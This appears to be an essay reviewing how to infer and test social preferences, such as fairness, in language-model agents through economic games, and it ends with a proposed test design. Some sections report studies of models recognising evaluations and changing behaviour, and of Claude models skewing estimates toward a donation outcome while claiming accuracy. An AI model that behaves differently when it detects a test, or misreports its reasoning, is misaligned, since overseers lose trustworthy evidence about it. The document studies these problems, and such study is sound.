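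Looking inside the agent may help distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls in a poker hand against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from how confidently he plays, that his are better. An algorithm that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance exceeds 50% would show that she wants the money. One that estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50% would show that she wants to flatter him. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the numbers inside a language model aren't named.

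Developers also know how they trained an agent, which is a kind of evidence nobody has about Alice. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the preferences Lu and colleagues recovered from their fine-tuned agents differed from the ones they had trained the agents to have.

### How far a guarantee reaches

The prediction claim has limits of its own. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, work out what tests in some domains imply about a domain that nobody has tested yet. For a fitted model σ and a sample *S* from a new domain, the transfer error is the average loss

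$$e(\sigma, S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(\sigma(x), y)$$

where $x$ describes a choice problem, $y$ is what the decision-maker chose, and $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $\sigma(x)$.

With data from *n* domains, the researcher fits the model on *r* of them, records its error on each of the others, repeats this for every possible selection, and pools the errors. If the new domain is an independent draw from the same distribution as the old ones, then

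$$P(\text{new error} \le \text{the } \tau\text{-quantile of the pooled errors}) \ge \tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}$$

With 44 domains, one of them used for fitting, and τ = 0.95, the probability is at least 91%. This result holds even if the utility function is wrong.

Few studies of AI agents have enough games to benefit from the formula. Abels and colleagues used three, which gives six transfers from one game to another. Even if they had drawn those games at random, the formula would guarantee only a 50% chance that the error in a fourth game stays within the largest of the six. A 90% guarantee requires 19 games. The 500 scenarios per game make each transfer error more precise, but they don't raise the guarantee because it depends on the number of games.

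The guarantee weakens when the new domain comes from a different distribution, for example because researchers test on convenient games while users deploy agents elsewhere. If any given kind of sample may be up to Γ times more or less likely in deployment than in testing, the last fraction becomes (*n* − *r*)/(*n* + Γ²). With 44 domains, the 91% falls to 77% for Γ = 3 and to 28% for Γ = 10. The error limit also rises, because the hardest domains may be the common ones in deployment. If deployment includes games that the test could never have drawn, no finite Γ covers them and the guarantee no longer holds. Manning and Horton's guarantee therefore covers only their family of 883,320 games.

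The choice of domain depends on the question. If a paper reports experiments at several sites, treating each site as a domain gives a forecast for new sites, including some in papers already seen, while treating each paper as a domain gives a forecast for new papers. For AI agents, a domain could be a set of payoffs, a game, a wording or a model version, and a guarantee for one of these does not cover the others.

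Andrews and colleagues also have evidence on when a utility function is useful. Each of their 44 domains was a group of subjects who stated how much money a lottery was worth to them. When predicting within a group, a random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees) did better than prospect theory, a standard model of choice under risk, in 38 of the 44 groups. It was much less reliable when predicting for a new group. The 95th percentile of its error, relative to the best fit any of the methods could achieve on the new group, was 6.42, compared with 2.62 for prospect theory.

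Prospect theory's advantage almost vanished in a study of 30 countries where nearly everyone saw the same lotteries. To see why, suppose a group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A utility function and a decision tree can both fit this perfectly, and both will be off by $1 for a second group that values it at $4. But for a new lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, the utility function predicts about $10.80, while the tree still predicts $3.

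If social preferences work the same way, a Fehr–Schmidt function should help most when the payoffs change, but it has no special advantage when the agent changes, as happens after further training.

### Remembered games, repeated tuning and recognised tests

The training data of language models includes a lot of writing about the ultimatum game. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that when models produce a familiar experimental result, observers cannot tell whether it emerged from the models' interaction or from their memory of the experiment. Manning and Horton note that statistical guarantees based on existing data would require data that played no part in building the model, a requirement they consider impossible to meet in practice.

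Changing a game's payoffs so that the remembered answer is no longer the best one can separate memory from calculation. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with twelve open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In one altered version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer out of 100 gets 40. He presented offers from 10 to 50 on a fixed schedule, because models that play both roles might never make a low offer. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, set its threshold for accepting offers where the incentive required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. One had a threshold only in the new version, at the human value.

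This is strong evidence of memory or poor calculation in several models, but the partial moves could have another explanation. Suppose the proposer gets nothing after a rejection. A selfish responder should then demand at least 40. An inequity-averse one with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 values rejection at 40 − 0.6 × 40 = 16, so she should accept anything above 33, compared with 25 in the ordinary game. This social preference therefore predicts a partial move, and the exact size of the move is a good test of it.

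Contamination can also come from the researcher. Suppose she tries 20 prompts with no real predictive power, each with a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. Keeping the test data out of the fitting doesn't prevent this if she looks at the test results and tries again. She would have to finalize the agent before seeing any test data, or draw new test games after every revision.

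A model may also recognise that it is in a test. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that models' judgements of whether a scenario was real correlated strongly with people's judgements. The signs of a test were evaluation jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. An economic game with tokens, rounds and a nameless partner has most of these features.

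The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing the suspicion that it was in a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several such studies. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering test awareness shifted safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, and their answers changed little or not at all.

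A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so removing its remarks about being tested may not remove the recognition. These studies also concern safety-relevant behaviour, and the effect on fairness in a dictator game could be smaller. There is no obvious reason for a model to act less selfishly in a token game when it recognises a test, although training that rewards looking considerate could have that effect.

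### Stakes, prompts and later training

No language model has been paid for its choices in these games, so the stakes are hypothetical whatever amount the prompt mentions. The stated amount can still affect choices a great deal, as it did for DeepSeek's ultimatum offers to other AIs. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, agents did worse in a prisoner's dilemma when the penalties were a tenth of their ordinary size, while ordinary and high stakes gave broadly similar results. With the small penalties and a Vietnamese prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the units and maximise its penalties. A utility function fitted to those choices would have represented this apparent error as a preference for larger penalties.

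Hypothetical games could still be informative about deployed agents, because a language model also receives a real payment as text, such as the output of a payment tool. If the model responds to real and hypothetical payments in the same way, a preference measured in a hypothetical game should also appear when the payment is real. The available evidence is not very encouraging. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites Yamin and colleagues' finding that the preferences models reveal in their choices are only moderately coherent, along with evidence that models' behaviour often diverges from the values they report.

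More capable models may do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred a model's underlying belief from some of its responses and used it to predict others. The strongest models came close to acting on a fixed threshold in that belief. When the researchers predicted a kind of response they had not yet observed, their predictions were clearly worse for weaker models. Stronger models were also more coherent across settings. The study measured beliefs, and coherent beliefs do not guarantee coherent social preferences, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable models will share the inconsistencies of GPT-4o or small open models.

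A new prompt may void a test result, depending on what it changes. Bin Tareaf found that presenting the same information differently, such as in a table, shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, such as by giving the model a prosocial persona or describing the actions in moral terms, shifted it in 56 of 111. A change in presentation can still have a large effect, as when swapping the order of two actions changed one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) likewise compares neutral, moral and risk-based descriptions of a single prisoner's dilemma. A developer who rewrites the system prompt should therefore test again, while one who only reformats it probably needs only a quick check.

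The effects of later training are harder to judge in advance. Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning on a prisoner's dilemma also changed GPT-4o's resistance to jailbreaks, and such side effects may also run the other way, so that training a model to write better code changes how it divides money. Andrews and colleagues' method could help forecast these effects. It also works for pairs of domains, such as data from before and after a policy change, provided that the pairs are independent draws from the same distribution. A developer with records of many past updates could treat each one as a pair, with a fit from before the update and choices from after it, and forecast how much the next update will damage the fit. Until she can make that forecast, a held-out test result applies only to the version she tested.

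### Is prediction enough?

Accurate prediction is enough for many users. Someone who simulates a market or has an agent split restaurant bills needs to know what the agent will do. On this view, asking whether the agent really values fairness adds nothing if the answer would not change any prediction, and Armstrong and Mindermann's odd accounts of an agent's preferences are harmless because they all predict the same policy.

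People concerned with safety object that the most important situations are the ones nobody can sample. An agent that shares fairly because it expects retaliation will stop when it no longer needs its partners' cooperation, and one that does so because it recognises the test will stop when it recognises that the test is over. Either could have an excellent record on held-out games. A developer who gives an agent wide powers is therefore relying on a claim about the agent's values, even if she doesn't state it.

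The safety view is right about such agents, but no behavioural test can fully meet its standard. A test can check predictions that follow from the value claim but not from its rivals. One such prediction is that a value should affect more than choices between payoffs. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer was above a threshold or, in other runs, below it. Most models gave different estimates in the two cases. Claude models often revised their estimates until the result favoured the good cause, while insisting that they were being accurate.

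Measured preferences do not always have effects that reach this far. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Betley and colleagues say they do not assume that a model pursues a value in all contexts. A model could really value fairness but only in some contexts, just as some people are fair to colleagues and ruthless towards competitors.

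### A test design

Suppose a language-model agent negotiates with suppliers for a small firm, and its developer has estimated α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, counting the firm's money as the agent's own payoff. The following test would check all three claims.

1. *Fix the predictions.* She records the model version, system prompt, α, β and λ, and publishes predictions from this fit and from each rival in the table above. She adds two simple benchmarks, the agent's average choice in the fitting data and a 50% guess.

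2. *Draw games at random.* A program combines rules, payoffs, numbers of players, wordings and stakes into a large family of games and draws 39 that stay sealed until the fit is final. The agent plays each one 100 times in fresh sessions, which measures a choice share to within a standard error of 5 percentage points. The fit should have a lower error than every rival. One further game from the same family then has at most a 1 in 40 chance of producing a larger error than all 39.

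3. *Add games on which the rivals disagree.* These include the four choices in the table, with the agent always as dictator or second mover so that its beliefs about the partner don't matter. She scores them separately, because hand-picked games would spoil the random sample.

4. *Move the remembered answer.* In the ultimatum game, she pays a responder who rejects 40 and the proposer nothing. The agent's lowest acceptable offer should rise from 25 to 33. A selfish agent's should rise from almost nothing to 40, and one that is repeating the literature should not change its threshold. Half the runs swap the order of the options. In separate sessions, she asks the agent to name each game and say whether it looks like a test, then checks whether the fit works equally well for the games it doesn't recognise.

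5. *Hide the game in the job.* The agent now works in a simulated office with a payment tool and divides unexpected savings of $10 to $10,000 with a supplier. The payoffs match those in step 3. She repeats this step and step 2, with newly drawn games, after every model update or substantial change to the prompt.

6. *Break the link between the action and the outcome.* The agent learns that the supplier's bank will seize any money it sends. With β = 0.6, a payment that arrives is worth making while the firm is ahead, because each dollar costs 1 and closes the gap by 2, for a net gain of 0.2. A payment that never arrives closes the gap by only 1 and loses 0.4. An agent that values equality should stop paying and use another route if there is one, such as a discount on the supplier's next order. An agent with a habit of sending half will keep sending it.

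7. *Let it think longer.* She repeats steps 3 and 6 with a larger reasoning budget, on the stated assumption that more reasoning reduces mistakes. If the agent's generosity was a mistake, it should shrink.

Failing step 2 refutes the prediction claim for this family of games, and failing step 5 refutes the stability claim. An agent that passes both but takes (60, 100) over (50, 50) in step 3 is probably not inequity-averse, however well the function predicted the random games. If the developer adjusts the prompt or the parameters after opening the 39 games, those games become fitting data, and the program has to draw another 39.
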